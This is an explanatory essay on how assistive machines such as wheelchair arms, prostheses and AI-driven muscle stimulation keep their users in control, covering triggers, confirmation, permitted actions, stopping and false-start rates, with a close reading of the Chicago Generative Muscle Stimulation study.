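# Keeping the user in control of an assistive AI system: who may start it, what it may do, and how it stops and reverts

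## Assistive machines and the question of who is in control

An assistive system is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically to help a person, the user, do something with their body or surroundings. Other people may also influence what the machine does, such as a caregiver in the room, an operator at a distance or the manufacturer, and they can want different things from the user. More than a billion people experience significant disability, according to an estimate in *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), a review of the robots that researchers have built to help them.

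### The main kinds

The classic assistive machine is a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The user steers the arm, often with a joystick, and motors at its joints move a gripper to an object and back. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, name the Kinova Jaco as the most widely deployed. It has a three-fingered gripper and six degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in six independent ways, and US state Medicaid programmes now reimburse it. A feeding robot uses similar hardware just to lift food from a plate to the user's mouth. Such machines do work that would otherwise need a human attendant, and *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) lists books, medication, paper, food and drink among the things they handle.

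A powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb, and its motors respond to signals such as the electrical activity of the user's remaining muscles. The LUKE arm, from the US developer DEKA, has up to ten powered degrees of freedom. An exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors that push or pull the user's own limbs. Patrick Slade, who builds wearable robots at Harvard, says in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026) that a motor can make movement harder when it is out of sync with the wearer, and that a fixed controller might help one person but hinder another.

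A smart wheelchair carries the whole person, and its sensors and software steer it around obstacles. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) sends small currents through the skin to make a muscle contract. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to generate the movements instead of replaying fixed ones. A brain-computer interface records brain activity, most often through electrodes on the scalp, and turns it into commands, but unlike the other machines, it relies on something else (a cursor, an arm, a chair) to do the moving.

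A wrong command to a robot arm sends the gripper to the wrong place, but the user may be able to lean away. With an exoskeleton or a muscle stimulator, the same kind of error moves the user's own knee or wrist.

### Why users rarely drive every joint themselves

The simplest way to keep users in control is to let them command every movement, which works well for some machines. A powered wheelchair on a flat floor needs only two inputs at any moment, how fast to go and how sharply to turn, and a joystick supplies both. Many people drive one without software help. Smart wheelchairs are for people who can't do so safely.

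A robotic arm is harder to control because it needs seven numbers, three to position the gripper, three to orient it, and one to open or close the fingers. A two-axis joystick supplies only two at a time, so the traditional solution is to switch between modes. The stick moves the gripper forward and sideways in one mode, moves it up and down in another, and rotates the wrist in a third. Covering all seven numbers takes at least four modes. Fetching a glass therefore takes a series of small pushes with a mode switch between each, and bringing it back repeats most of the series.

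Farhadi and colleagues report that frequent mode switches slow the task drastically and strain the user's attention. The user has to remember which mode is active, because a push that moves the gripper left in one mode may roll the wrist and empty the glass in another. Software can do the switching, but *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) points out that users must then anticipate the switches, which can also be demanding.

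Many users have controls more limited than a joystick. Some sip and puff on a tube, tilt their head, or look at a target while a camera tracks their eyes. Someone with a single head switch can signal only left or right. Brain signals recorded from the scalp carry little information, and blinks and muscle movement interfere with them. The signals also vary between people, and between sessions for the same person. Users need long training to produce them reliably, and get tired. A tremor, which may be part of the reason someone needs the arm, can corrupt the reading further.

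A machine with many joints is hard to control through a narrow channel. Farhadi and colleagues call purely manual operation of such machines "often impractical and slow", which seems right given that limit alone.

### Shared autonomy, and what it leaves open

A fully autonomous robot can leave the user disempowered and vulnerable when it misinterprets the goal or the surroundings. Shared autonomy falls between full autonomy and full user control, with the user and the machine both contributing to the same action.

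Control of an assistive machine can range from mostly manual to fully automatic. Near the manual end, the user steers and the software only smooths the motion or keeps the gripper off the table edge. With more automation, the user and the machine may control different joints, so that the user positions the gripper while the machine handles its angle and grip, or both may command the same joints at once while the software merges their commands. Near the automatic end, the user picks a goal, such as a particular cup, and the machine plans and carries out every movement. At the far end, the machine picks the goal as well. Many systems move along this range during use, because the user asks for more help or because the software's estimate of what the user wants has become more certain. Engineers call this adjustable autonomy.

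Farhadi and colleagues describe shared autonomy as an arrangement in which the human provides the strategic intent and "retains final authority". That is a reasonable aim, but the definition does not ensure that a system achieves it. A machine's level of automation shows who does the work, but only indirectly who is in charge. A system can merge the user's commands with its own so smoothly that she cannot tell which part was hers and has no way to cancel the rest. An arm that does all the moving, but only after she asks and only until she says stop, may leave her with more authority than one she partly steers.

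Their main argument for keeping the human as leader is that autonomous systems often lack common sense and a nuanced grasp of human values, though they also mention accountability and the user's experience of agency. The main argument gets weaker as machines improve. Disabled people have a different reason for wanting control, which does not weaken as machines become more capable.

### Help that nobody asked for

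Bronwyn Berg, a wheelchair user in British Columbia, was on the street when a man she didn't know grabbed her chair and began to push. In the BBC's *Woman adds spikes to wheelchair to stop strangers pushing her uninvited* (2019), she recalls that she screamed and no one stopped to help. She says the chair is an extension of herself, so anyone who grabs it is grabbing her. Her partner Hal Bennett, who also uses a wheelchair, made metal spikes for the handles of her chair. He says they won't draw blood but hurt anyone who grips hard enough to push.

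The same thing happened to Melissa Parker in a supermarket. The man moving her wheelchair didn't speak and didn't stop when she pleaded with him. According to The Canary's *Hands Off Our Handles* (2025), she had to stop the wheels herself, which took the skin off her fingers.

Neither woman objects to help. Berg has needed it to get up hills. In *A stranger grabbed my wheelchair and silently started pushing me*, Parker writes that she is grateful for a hand with a steep ramp or a high shelf. On those occasions people, unlike the stranger, ask her first and leave her a choice.

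Unrequested help can do harm even when it is well meant, partly because the helper often knows less than the person being helped. The BBC cites a man who said a stranger pushed him off a tram before his guide dog had signalled that it was safe to go. It also cites people who suffered broken knuckles and dislocated fingers from unrequested help.

In *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies*, an essay first published in The Conversation, Elaine Short, a disabled roboticist at Tufts University, proposes that designers of assistive machines treat assistance as a collaboration between equals. She reports that earlier researchers working on robot arms had assumed people would ignore the software's help. Her lab found that people noticed it quickly, tried to work out what it was doing, and then tried to get it to do what they wanted. They could even water their plants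 with a robot that its makers had trained to carry a cup of water, a use no designer had planned. Users have purposes that nobody foresaw, which is a practical argument for giving them control, in addition to the moral one.

A robot arm differs from the stranger in the supermarket because its user has usually agreed to have it, whereas the stranger has no permission at all. But agreeing to have an arm is not the same as asking it for a drink, and it leaves open when the arm may move and how far.

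In *General comment No. 5* (2017), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the right to live independently under the UN disability convention. It defines independence as "the freedom to choose and control" and warns against reading it solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. With personal assistance, the disabled person decides who provides the help, and how, when and where. That passage concerns human assistants, so applying it to a robot arm requires a small inference.

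If the inference holds, a machine can do all the physical work without making its user less independent. The Committee also says that people may choose how much personal control to keep. Someone might want to approve each spoonful at lunch with friends, but let the machine feed them without asking when they are alone and tired. A design that always requires approval also fails to respect that person's choice.

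### One episode of assistance

Suppose a woman who cannot move her arms has a robot arm on her wheelchair, and wants a drink of water.

The arm stays idle until there is a request, though it has power and its camera may be running. She can make the request, and perhaps her caregiver can too, or perhaps the software, if someone has set it to offer water every hour. We call the authority to start the system the activation right, and the signal by which a person exercises it (a button, a word, a gesture, a brain signal) the trigger. After the request, but before the arm moves, the software still has to work out what she meant, including which glass she wants and whether to bring it to her mouth or just within reach.

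In a careful design, the system states its plan after a request, and the user approves it with a second signal. Many machines lack this step. With a joystick, a single push requests, approves and starts the movement. If the system infers the goal from the start of that push, it may already be moving toward a glass the user never chose.

An assistive arm's permitted action scope is the set of actions it may take once started. Designers can limit this scope by task, body part, space, force, speed or time. If a user approves bringing a glass to her lips, that approval doesn't obviously cover tipping the glass or pushing aside a phone that is in the way. If she touches the joystick while the arm is moving, the system has two competing commands and needs a rule for combining them, which engineers call arbitration.

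The arm stops when it finishes, when a part fails, when its permission runs out, or when she overrides it by giving a command that takes precedence over whatever it is doing. Stopping can be dangerous, for example if the arm freezes while holding a full glass above her lap or an exoskeleton goes limp halfway up a staircase. A further stage, reversion, therefore moves the system to a safe state or returns manual control to her. A safe state is a condition of body, machine and surroundings in which it is acceptable for the system to do nothing more. Returning the arm safely to its rest does not undo effects such as spilled water. The degree to which anyone can undo an action's effects on the world is called reversibility, and it is separate from reversion.

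Each of the three design choices applies to a different part of this episode. Who may start the system, and by what signal, covers the period from idle to approved. What the system may do covers the time while it acts, and how it stops and reverts covers the end. Designers can't settle these choices one at a time, because the user relies on the stop far more when a single word authorises a whole meal than when each spoonful needs its own trigger.

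"Activation right" and "permitted action scope" are convenient labels, and an engineer would recognise the practices sooner than the terms. The survey by Farhadi and colleagues covers the same ideas under other names. It describes control authority, which may pass between human and machine at "specific triggers", and fixed autonomy, in which designers assign that authority in advance for a stretch of the task. Limits on action appear in parallel schemes, where the human and the machine each control their own joints, and in the requirements of ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal-care robots, which include compliant forces and predictable fault handling. "Control authority" is the broadest of these terms, but it does not separate the right to start the machine from the range of what it may then do. The two can be set independently. For example, a caregiver might have the right to start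 the arm, but only for meals.

### Three things that "control" can mean

Saying that the woman with the glass is in control can mean that she caused the outcome, that she could have prevented it, or that she feels she caused it. These are usually true together, so one word covers all three, but with an assistive machine some can be true without the others.

Suppose a woman uses a brain-computer interface to control an assistive arm, and she only selects the goal. She picks the glass from a set of options and the arm does the rest. This takes much less effort than commanding each movement by thought, which is slow and tiring. Her choice causes the drink to arrive, but if the interface has no way to send a stop command while the arm is moving, she can't prevent a spill that she sees coming.

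If the arm instead starts on the software's guess and the user has a head switch that halts it, she can prevent the outcome, but she didn't bring it about, and it would be odd to treat her silence as a request. To prevent it, she has to notice the movement, understand where it is heading, and get a signal through in time. For a brain signal, Farhadi and colleagues give 100 to 200 milliseconds as the usual budget for processing alone, before any motor begins to brake. She also has to be able to send the signal safely. Parker did stop her wheelchair, but she lost the skin on her fingers doing it.

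The feeling of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is the hardest of the three to pin down. If she pushes the joystick towards the blue glass, and the software ignores the push but fetches that glass anyway because it had already guessed she wanted it, she will probably feel that she did it. If the software guesses the red glass instead, she will lose that feeling, although she had no influence over the arm in either case. Farhadi and colleagues observe that accurate inference makes assistance feel like an extension of the user's will, while poor inference leads to frustrating conflict. If so, the feeling may depend more on how well the machine guesses than on how much authority the user has, and it will be strongest when she has had no occasion to find out whether the stop works.

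Their survey is not quite consistent about how shared autonomy affects the user's feeling of control. In one place it says that studies consistently find shared autonomy preserves the sense of agency, and in another that greater robot autonomy improves performance but can diminish the operator's feeling of control. Perhaps "preserves" means "keeps enough of". Either way, a questionnaire about how much control a user felt can't show whether she could have stopped the arm. To find that out, someone has to test the stop itself, using the signal she would normally use, when she is tired.

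## One system followed from request to stop: AI that moves the user's muscles

*Generative Muscle Stimulation*, by Ho and colleagues at the University of Chicago, describes a system that acts through the user's own muscles rather than an arm or gripper. The system has nearly every stage of the episode with the glass: a trigger, a stated plan, a confirmation, limits on the movement and several ways to stop it. The team presented the paper in April 2026 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, where it won a best paper award.

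### How electricity moves a muscle

Electrical muscle stimulation makes a muscle contract whether or not the person meant it to. Physiotherapists have used the technique for decades, according to the University of Chicago's *Enhancing Multitasking Efficiency*. Software can vary the strength, frequency and width of the pulses, but someone first has to place the electrodes and calibrate the settings for each person. Deep muscles are hard to reach, the skin tingles under the electrodes, and precise movements are still difficult.

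Stimulation also often lacks the force to finish a task. In the Chicago tests, it could show a participant's hand how to turn a locked cap, but people had to supply the extra effort themselves. Lopes (2026), who heads the lab, says in *Our Lab at CHI 2026* that the aim is to teach the user's body how to do a task, not to do it for her. The limited force gives her some control by default, because a task that needs her strength won't get done without her. But it doesn't protect her when a movement needs little strength, such as a turn of the neck.

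Affordance++, an earlier system that Lopes and two colleagues published in 2015, stored movement sequences for six objects. Its sequence for a spray can made the user's hand shake the can before painting, and it would do the same with a can of cooking oil. At CHI, two of the students demonstrated the new system on stage with a single can. The system made the user shake the can before spraying when it was aimed at the conference logo, but not when it was aimed at croissants.

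This flexibility means the user agrees to arm movements that nobody has tried. With six stored sequences, a designer can try every movement in advance and the user can learn them all, but a generated movement can only be checked after she asks for it.

### From a spoken request to a plan

Ho and colleagues describe a traveller in Germany who can't work out how to open a tilt-and-turn window, which opens from the side when the handle points sideways and tilts at the top when the handle points up. She wears glasses with a camera and a microphone, and a suit fitted with electrodes and motion sensors. She says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation". The software has to detect the wake word, "EMS", before it treats her speech as a request.

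The software combines a photograph from the glasses with the user's location and the output of any previous request. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, uses this information to write a short tutorial for the task. Separate vision software works out which hand is holding what, because a language model may produce right-handed instructions even when the object is in the user's left hand.

The model then breaks the tutorial into movements. It needs her posture to do this, so a set of rules turns the readings from the suit and the camera into phrases such as "palm up". Next, the model matches each movement to entries in a list of stimulations that the electrodes can deliver. Without the list, a general model may identify that a handle has to turn but still choose the wrong muscle, or produce a command that no stimulator can run.

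A rule-based program with no language model then checks each instruction against a table of joint limits and the current position of the user's joints. It stops an instruction if the movement is anatomically impossible, or if the joint is already at the end of its range. Where it can, it shares the movement with the next joint towards the torso. In one published example, a 45-degree movement of the wrist becomes 14 degrees at the wrist and 31 at the elbow.

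The window example shows why these rules are needed. To open the window, the user has to turn its handle 180 degrees, from straight down to straight up. The language model got the angle right, but its plan had the wrist do the whole rotation, which is impossible. The rules detected the impossible angle and added elbow and shoulder movements. When Ho and colleagues generated the plan again without the joint limits, the 180-degree wrist rotation stayed in. They were comparing only written instructions at that point, so no participant's wrist was at risk.

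The joint table covers only anatomy. A movement well within the elbow's range can still tip a pan of hot oil, and the table would not block it.

Stimulation strength has a separate limit, set by calibrating the stimulation so that it causes the user no pain. The equipment may not impose a limit of its own. Teslasuit, which makes the suit in the Chicago demonstrations, offers developers a software framework with a kill switch for stimulation, but its documentation leaves the application's developer to set sensible upper limits on strength. The Chicago team names a different Teslasuit software layer, so this is only a hint that their own application has to set the limit.

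### What the user approves

The software took 23.6 seconds on average to produce a plan across twelve test tasks, because it calls a language model over the internet three times. A plain model called once took 7.2 seconds. By the time the traveller hears anything, the photograph used for the plan is more than 20 seconds old. Ho and colleagues chose examples where this delay doesn't matter, with no fast actions and no outside events to react to.

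The system then reads out a summary, "I will move fingers and arm", and waits. She answers "EMS, continue", and the stimulation makes her close her fingers round the handle, turn it upwards and pull.

The confirmation is a safeguard, but a summary like this one lists only which parts of her body will move, not how far, in what order or for what purpose. She would know something was wrong if it mentioned her neck, but she couldn't tell from "fingers and arm" that the plan would have her pull a lever one step too early.

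One approval can also cover several attempts. After each movement, the system photographs the result and the language model picks the next step from its existing list. It can skip a step the user has done herself, or repeat one up to five times. In another example, where the user is opening a pill bottle, the stimulation makes her hand grip, turn, release and turn back until the cap comes off or she stops it. Ho and colleagues do not describe any new confirmation between repeats. When the cap stays on and she asks for something different, the system generates a new plan, to push and turn, and waits for her approval again.

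### Stopping it and turning it down

The simplest way to end the stimulation is to say "EMS stop". The user can also tell the system to pause, slow down or resume. A separate process handles these commands, so a stop doesn't have to wait for a language model to finish its answer, though it does have to wait for speech recognition. In the published examples "stop" follows the wake word, and Ho and colleagues don't say whether a startled "stop!" would work by itself.

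The user can also stop the system by resisting. If her joint moves against the direction the stimulation should produce, the system treats this as a cancellation and ends the interaction. A collision that pushes the limb the wrong way has the same effect. Resisting needs no words, and many people would probably do it anyway when a limb starts moving wrongly. But it takes enough voluntary strength to overcome a stimulated muscle, so someone with a paralysed arm, who might have the most to gain from stimulation, can't stop it this way.

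If the joint doesn't move for three seconds, the system stops the stimulation without any signal from her. She can set it to "full" mode, which then ends the whole interaction, or "partial" mode, which skips that stimulation and continues with the plan. If she objects by stiffening her arm and holding it still, the system in partial mode may move on to stimulating her fingers.

She can also set the strength of the stimulation by choosing one of three modes. "Actuate" uses the calibrated maximum and "nudge" uses a medium strength. "Tactile" uses a current too weak to make the muscle contract, so she feels a hint of the movement on her skin but has to make it herself, which leaves her in complete control of her limbs. She can also use the two gentler modes to feel a plan before she allows it at full strength.

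### How close the plans came to an expert's

Ho and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributes. Three of the researchers, with a combined 23 years of experience in muscle stimulation, first wrote instructions by hand for twelve tasks, including opening a tin of paint, unclipping a cycling shoe from its pedal and placing the left hand on a golf club. Writing and checking the instructions took about 20 hours.

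The team then compared these expert instructions with the ones each version generated, adding up points for the changes needed to turn one list into the other. A lower total is better. A missing instruction adds 6 points and an unnecessary one adds 1. Using the wrong side of the body or the wrong joint adds 2, and moving the right joint in the wrong way adds 1. An angle beyond a joint's limit adds 2, as does a badly formatted instruction.

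| Version | Mean weighted distance | Mean unweighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without body pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without context (photograph, location, specific request) | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without joint limits and related body knowledge | 30.8 | 13 |
| Plain language model | 45.6 | 19 |

The full system came closest to the experts on all twelve tasks. Without the context, it left out winding the disposable camera's film and only pressed the shutter. Without body pose, it treated both hands as already on the golf club and produced no instructions. The plain model did worst, even though it had the list of valid movements and the required format.

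Ho and colleagues report about three times fewer errors, based on weighted scores of 45.6 and 15.4. Without the weights, the ratio is about two. The benefit of the body knowledge also shrinks, from half the distance to 10 against 13. Part of the weighted gap comes from the scoring, which penalises impossible angles separately, and only the versions without joint limits produced any. Ho and colleagues also created the reference answers themselves, and other movements could achieve the same result. There is good evidence that the joint limits help, but the size of the benefit depends a lot on how errors are counted.

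A score of 15.4 is also well above zero. Two or three missing steps per task would produce roughly that score, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the system never matched the experts perfectly. Users can therefore expect to receive some flawed instructions through their own muscles, so it matters whether they would notice.

### What people did with wrong instructions

Twelve people, with an average age of 25, each tried six tasks. They removed the stone from an avocado with a special tool, opened a child-proof pill bottle, painted with a spray can, took two pictures with a disposable camera, moved nails with a magnetic sweeper and opened a tilt-and-turn window. The experimenters placed 26 electrodes on each participant, some of them decoys so that nobody could guess which muscles a task would need. They asked participants to let the stimulation guide them and to think aloud.

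Only the window came with correct instructions from the start. In the other five tasks the team planted an error:

- for the pill bottle, the stimulation left out the push that releases the lock;
- for the sweeper, it pulled the release lever before the magnet had picked up any nails;
- for the camera, it added meaningless movements;
- for the avocado, it turned the neck instead of the hand;
- for the spray can, it shook the left hand while the can was in the right.

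A participant who said "EMS, think again" received the correct version.

Participants succeeded in 92% of the 72 trials, and in 90% of the trials with a planted error. All twelve opened the window. One person never got the pill bottle open. In the other five failures, participants painted with the spray can but didn't report understanding that they should shake it first. Ho and colleagues were stricter than they needed to be in counting these as failures.

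They report that people recovered without asking for a new plan in 28% of trials, and by asking for one in 65%. The two percentages seem to have different denominators. The first matches 15 of the 54 successes, and the second matches 39 of all 60 error trials. Together, the 15 and 39 trials account for all 54 successes.

Many participants noticed the error as soon as they felt it. Others let the movement finish and saw that it had achieved nothing. One of them found that the stimulation was only pushing the paper around. Another participant noticed that the wrong hand was shaking and copied the movement with the other. One said that "the body's intuitions help notice errors right away", whereas written instructions have to be read and sometimes checked. This is a plausible advantage of muscle stimulation, but the team didn't compare it with text, pictures or speech.

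Four people mistook meaningless movements for purposeful ones. In the camera task, one participant took the elbow movements as a prompt to look through the viewfinder, and another thought they meant putting the camera down. Their trials could still end in success, so the success rate overstates how often people detected a fault. Going along with a strange movement because there seems to be a reason for it is harmless with a disposable camera, but could be harmful with a kitchen knife.

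Participants rated their understanding of the instructions at 5.8 out of 7 on average. Each used spoken commands to ask for a repeat about 15 times over the session and for a repeat of a single step about 7 times. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between understanding and the number of commands, and concluded that people also used the commands to explore. They report a p-value of 4.42 for this, which must be an error because a p-value cannot exceed 1.

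The study had no comparison group working without stimulation. Some people can open a pill bottle unaided, and anyone who has used a spray can already knows how to paint with one. The 92% therefore shows that people could cope with this system and its errors, but not how much it helped them.

### The controls that the study left out

Ho and colleagues prepared all the stimulation in advance. They had the system generate instructions from photographs of an experimenter's hands and posture, then asked participants to take the same starting positions. This avoided the wait of more than 20 seconds, and it meant the system did not have to fit its plans to each participant's actual posture.

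When a participant spoke a command, an experimenter triggered the response. The team used this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, to keep speech recognition errors out of the results. They also switched off the spoken summary so that participants would react to the stimulation alone, and kept the strength at "actuate".

These are reasonable choices for studying how people interpret movements that a machine makes with their bodies, but they also removed much of what would keep a user in control. No participant heard a plan and approved it. The spoken stop depends on voice recognition, which was replaced in the study by a human listener who could understand mumbling or a half-finished sentence. Ho and colleagues do not report measuring how long any stop takes or testing whether people can reliably cancel a movement by resisting it.

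The missing confirmation step could have changed the results in either direction, and the study doesn't show which is more likely. A summary that mentioned the neck might have exposed the avocado error before anyone's head turned. But people who hear "I will move fingers and arm" for the twentieth time may say "continue" without listening.

Ho and colleagues argue that the system preserves users' autonomy because it acts only when they invoke it, waits for confirmation and always offers a way to stop. This is a fair description of an unusually careful design. But the experiment mostly tested the participants' judgement rather than the controls, and the participants were good at spotting and working around bad instructions. The team reports no participants with a motor impairment, who might have fewer ways to correct an error. It also did not measure the sense of agency, which the same lab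 has studied elsewhere.

Everyday use is still some way off. In a University of Chicago article about the project, Lopes calls the system a first step and compares it to a "superhero suit" that researchers are trying out in the lab.

### Human Operator

A team of six built a simpler machine of the same kind, Human Operator, during a 48-hour hackathon at the MIT Media Lab in 2026. According to Human Operator's *We gave AI a body*, the user says what she wants to do and a head-mounted camera captures the scene. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, chooses a movement, and relays direct the stimulation to her muscles. One team member's project page, also titled *Human Operator*, gives "Hey Operator, play the melody" as an example request.

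The makers describe stimulation that guides a small range of brief finger and wrist movements. In their demonstrations, it makes a hand wave, play a simple tune on a piano and form an "OK" sign. Their website describes no plan for the user to approve and no way to stop a movement after it starts. The prototype may still have both, since the website gives only a short description of a weekend's work. In the *Human Operator* press kit, He, Danry and colleagues write that stimulation can be dangerous if misused and requires "calibration, caution, and informed consent".

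Informed consent is agreement to wear the electrodes, whereas the Chicago system has the user confirm a particular plan. In the process the makers describe, the user's request for a movement also triggers it, and the model chooses the movement based on how it interprets her words and the scene.

Giving up control was part of the project's appeal. The team member who wrote the project page recalls that it was rewarding to feel a machine "successfully hijack your joints". The page presents the work as a provocation meant to start a discussion about agency and control.

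## Signals that start the system, and what one start authorises

How often the first signal goes wrong determines whether a second one, like the Chicago system's confirmation, is worth the wait. A trigger can fire when nobody meant it to (a false start) or fail to fire when somebody did (a miss). Giving the signal also takes the user time and effort, and can be embarrassing in public.

Improving one of these properties usually makes another worse. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* reports on a brain implant whose user picks letters on a screen by attempting to grasp. The software registers a click once it receives enough votes from a classifier that reads the brain signal. With a seven-vote threshold, it detected 94.9% of attempted clicks and produced 1.74 false ones an hour. With a four-vote threshold, it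 detected 97.8%, but false clicks rose to 6.03 an hour. These figures are medians, and neither difference was statistically significant. On a simpler communication board with a ten-vote threshold, there were no false clicks, but the software detected only 93% of attempts and took a median of 1.23 seconds to respond.

How easy the system should be to start depends on what a false start does. A wrong letter takes a moment to delete, but a prosthetic hand that opens at the wrong time can drop a hot drink in someone's lap.

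### False starts over a whole day

Even a small error rate can produce many false starts, because the detector runs all day. Suppose it checks the user's signal 10 times a second for 16 waking hours, making 10 × 3,600 × 16 = 576,000 decisions. If 0.01% of them wrongly come out as "start", the user gets about 58 false starts a day.

Real requests are much rarer than the detector's decisions. If she wants the arm 40 times a day and the detector catches 95% of her requests, there are 38 real starts and 58 false ones, so about three in five starts are false.

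A confirmation step greatly reduces false starts. If the detector for the second signal wrongly passes 1% of them, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 0.6 false starts a day remain, or four a week. To match this without confirmation, the first detector could be wrong only once in a million decisions.

The confirmation has drawbacks too. If it also catches 95% of genuine signals, only about 36 of her 40 requests succeed at the first try, instead of 38. She has to give a second signal for every request. The 58 false starts still happen, and each one now produces a question, at a rate of three or four an hour. Someone interrupted that often may turn the system off.

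The figure of 0.6 also relies on the two detectors failing independently, and they often won't. A spasm, a coughing fit or a bumpy pavement can disturb both signals, particularly if both come from the same sensor. Suppose one false start in ten comes from a disturbance that lasts long enough to have an even chance of passing the confirmation as well. The daily total is then 57.6 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01), which is about 3.4, nearly six times the original estimate. A confirmation that uses a different part of the body and a different sensor, such as a head switch after a spoken request, should let fewer false starts through. But many people who need an assistive arm can give only one signal reliably.

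False starts also tend to come in bursts, because successive decisions use mostly the same data. An average of 58 a day could mean a quiet morning followed by dozens in one hour. If the software ignores new triggers for a few seconds after each start, a burst does less damage, but the user also has to wait before asking for anything else.

### A trigger for use at night

Measurements from a brain implant show how far a real detector's error rate can differ from its usual level. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease. She controlled a communication computer by attempting to tap the fingers of her right hand. A brief change in the brain signal counted as a click, and one lasting more than 7.6 seconds counted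 as an "escape", which let her leave a menu or call a caregiver quickly.

The team ran both daytime detectors over 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she wasn't using the system, so every detection was false. The detectors registered 245 clicks and 13 escapes an hour. The implant sent five readings a second, so about one reading in 73 produced a false click. That is more than a hundred times the error rate in the worked example, even though the detectors had been highly accurate by day. Her brain signals were stronger and more variable at night.

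The escape works a little like a confirmation by repetition, because it needs the same signal for much longer. It produced about a nineteenth as many false activations as the click, but that was still 13 an hour, or over a hundred in an eight-hour night. The two were separate commands, not successive steps, so this is only a rough guide to how a confirmation would perform. It suggests that requiring more of the same signal gives limited protection when the signal has changed.

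Leinders and colleagues designed a night-time trigger that a sleeping brain would be unlikely to produce by accident. Caregivers taped the user's eyes shut to protect them, so she took her timing from her ventilator instead of visual prompts. The ventilator completed a breathing cycle about every four seconds. She attempted to move her hand during one cycle and rested during the next, repeating this at least eleven times. The software looked for a rebound in the signal after each attempt and counted only rebounds that came 6 to 10 seconds apart. Calling a caregiver this way took about a minute and a half.

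She used it for two years. Caregivers logged 337 nights, of which 79% had no errors, 8% had false calls and 15% had missed calls. The team once lowered the required repetitions from eleven to ten to reduce missed calls, but there were two false calls the next night. They went back to eleven because she preferred fewer false calls to fewer missed ones. An outside designer might well have chosen the opposite, since a missed call could leave her in pain.

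This trigger only summoned a person, who asked her whether she had meant to call. That question was also a confirmation, and it was far more flexible than any a machine offers. It stopped working when her illness progressed so far that caregivers could no longer tell what she had intended.

### How much one start covers

A start can authorise a single movement, a whole task or a session of many tasks. The authorisation can also last only as long as the user keeps giving the signal.

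The narrowest arrangement is tiring. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), eleven non-disabled people used a wheelchair-type robot arm to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With a joystick and standard mode switching, a task took an average of 112 seconds, 11 mode changes and 53 pauses in joystick input. A better choice of axes reduced this to 77 seconds, 7 mode changes and 31 pauses, which is still a lot of signalling for one such task.

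When one start authorises more of a task, the user gives fewer signals and has fewer chances to make a mistake. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes a robot arm that Zhou and colleagues controlled with brain and eye signals. In a task of reaching for a drink, grasping it and drinking, people who steered the arm directly gave an average of 28.9 commands, including 2.25 errors. When the software took over part of the work, they gave an average of 9.4 commands, including 0.35 errors. But each command then set off more movement, so the remaining errors could have larger effects, which an error count doesn't measure.

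People who program industrial robots often stand within reach of them, so factories have long had to decide how much a single press of a button should allow. *Enabling device and hold-to-run functionality*, part of a robot manual, describes one answer, called hold-to-run, in which the robot moves while the operator presses a button and stops as soon as she releases it. A joystick that sets the speed of an assistive arm works in much the same way. A false start does less harm under hold-to-run because the movement ends when the accidental signal does, but the user can't rest until the task is finished.

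The other answer is an enabling switch, which the operator also has to hold, but which doesn't start anything. It gives permission for the robot to move, and a separate control starts it. The usual kind has three positions:

- fully released, the robot can't move;
- pressed halfway, it may move if the operator also gives a start command;
- squeezed hard, it stops.

IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that the switch has a third position because some people let go when startled and others grip harder. A two-position switch would not protect those who grip harder. *Operation of enabling switches*, a manual that cites the machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1, adds that easing off from the hard squeeze to the halfway position must not restore permission. Otherwise a frightened operator could restart the robot just by relaxing her hand.

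The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for enabling switches (IEC, 2020) says that when the operator is no longer holding the switch in the enabling position, it must both trigger a stop and prevent a new start. If it only triggered a stop, the next accidental signal could restart the machine.

An assistive arm could separate permission from command in the same way. The user might hold a switch to allow movement during a meal and give a short signal for each spoonful. A false signal would do nothing while she wasn't holding the switch. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020) also illustrates foot-operated and joystick types, so the switch need not be a hand grip. But the three positions require a user who can let go or clench at will. A person with spasms may clench when she means to let go, and a person with weak muscles may not be able to hold the halfway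 position through a meal.

Releasing a control can reverse a movement as well as stop it. In the rotation mode that Wang and colleagues designed, the gripper turns as far as the user tilts the joystick and returns to its original angle when she releases it. To keep the new angle, she has to leave the mode while still holding the stick. She can therefore undo an unintended rotation by letting go.

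### A prosthetic hand that waits for a gesture

Some prosthetic hands can now grasp and release objects by themselves. A camera on the wrist films the object, and a neural network controls the fingers. Release is harder than grasping because these systems usually treat a nearby surface as a sign that the user wants to let go, and there may be no surface nearby when the user wants to hand a bottle to someone else.

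*Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2025) tested three gestures that let the user of a partly autonomous prosthetic hand deliberately start its actions: shaking the wrist, flapping the elbow and shrugging the shoulder. A small motion sensor strapped to the arm or shoulder detected the gestures.

The detector keeps the last 40 sensor readings, or about four seconds of data. It subtracts each reading from the next, which removes slow drift and makes quick back-and-forth movement stand out. It then looks for peaks and valleys beyond two thresholds, Δ + SΔ and Δ − SΔ, where Δ is the average over the window and S is a multiplier that the team tuned by trial for each gesture. The thresholds move further apart as the average rises, which should prevent some false starts when the arm is moving a lot. When the arm is nearly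 still, the average falls close to zero and almost any twitch would cross the thresholds, so the software switches to fixed values.

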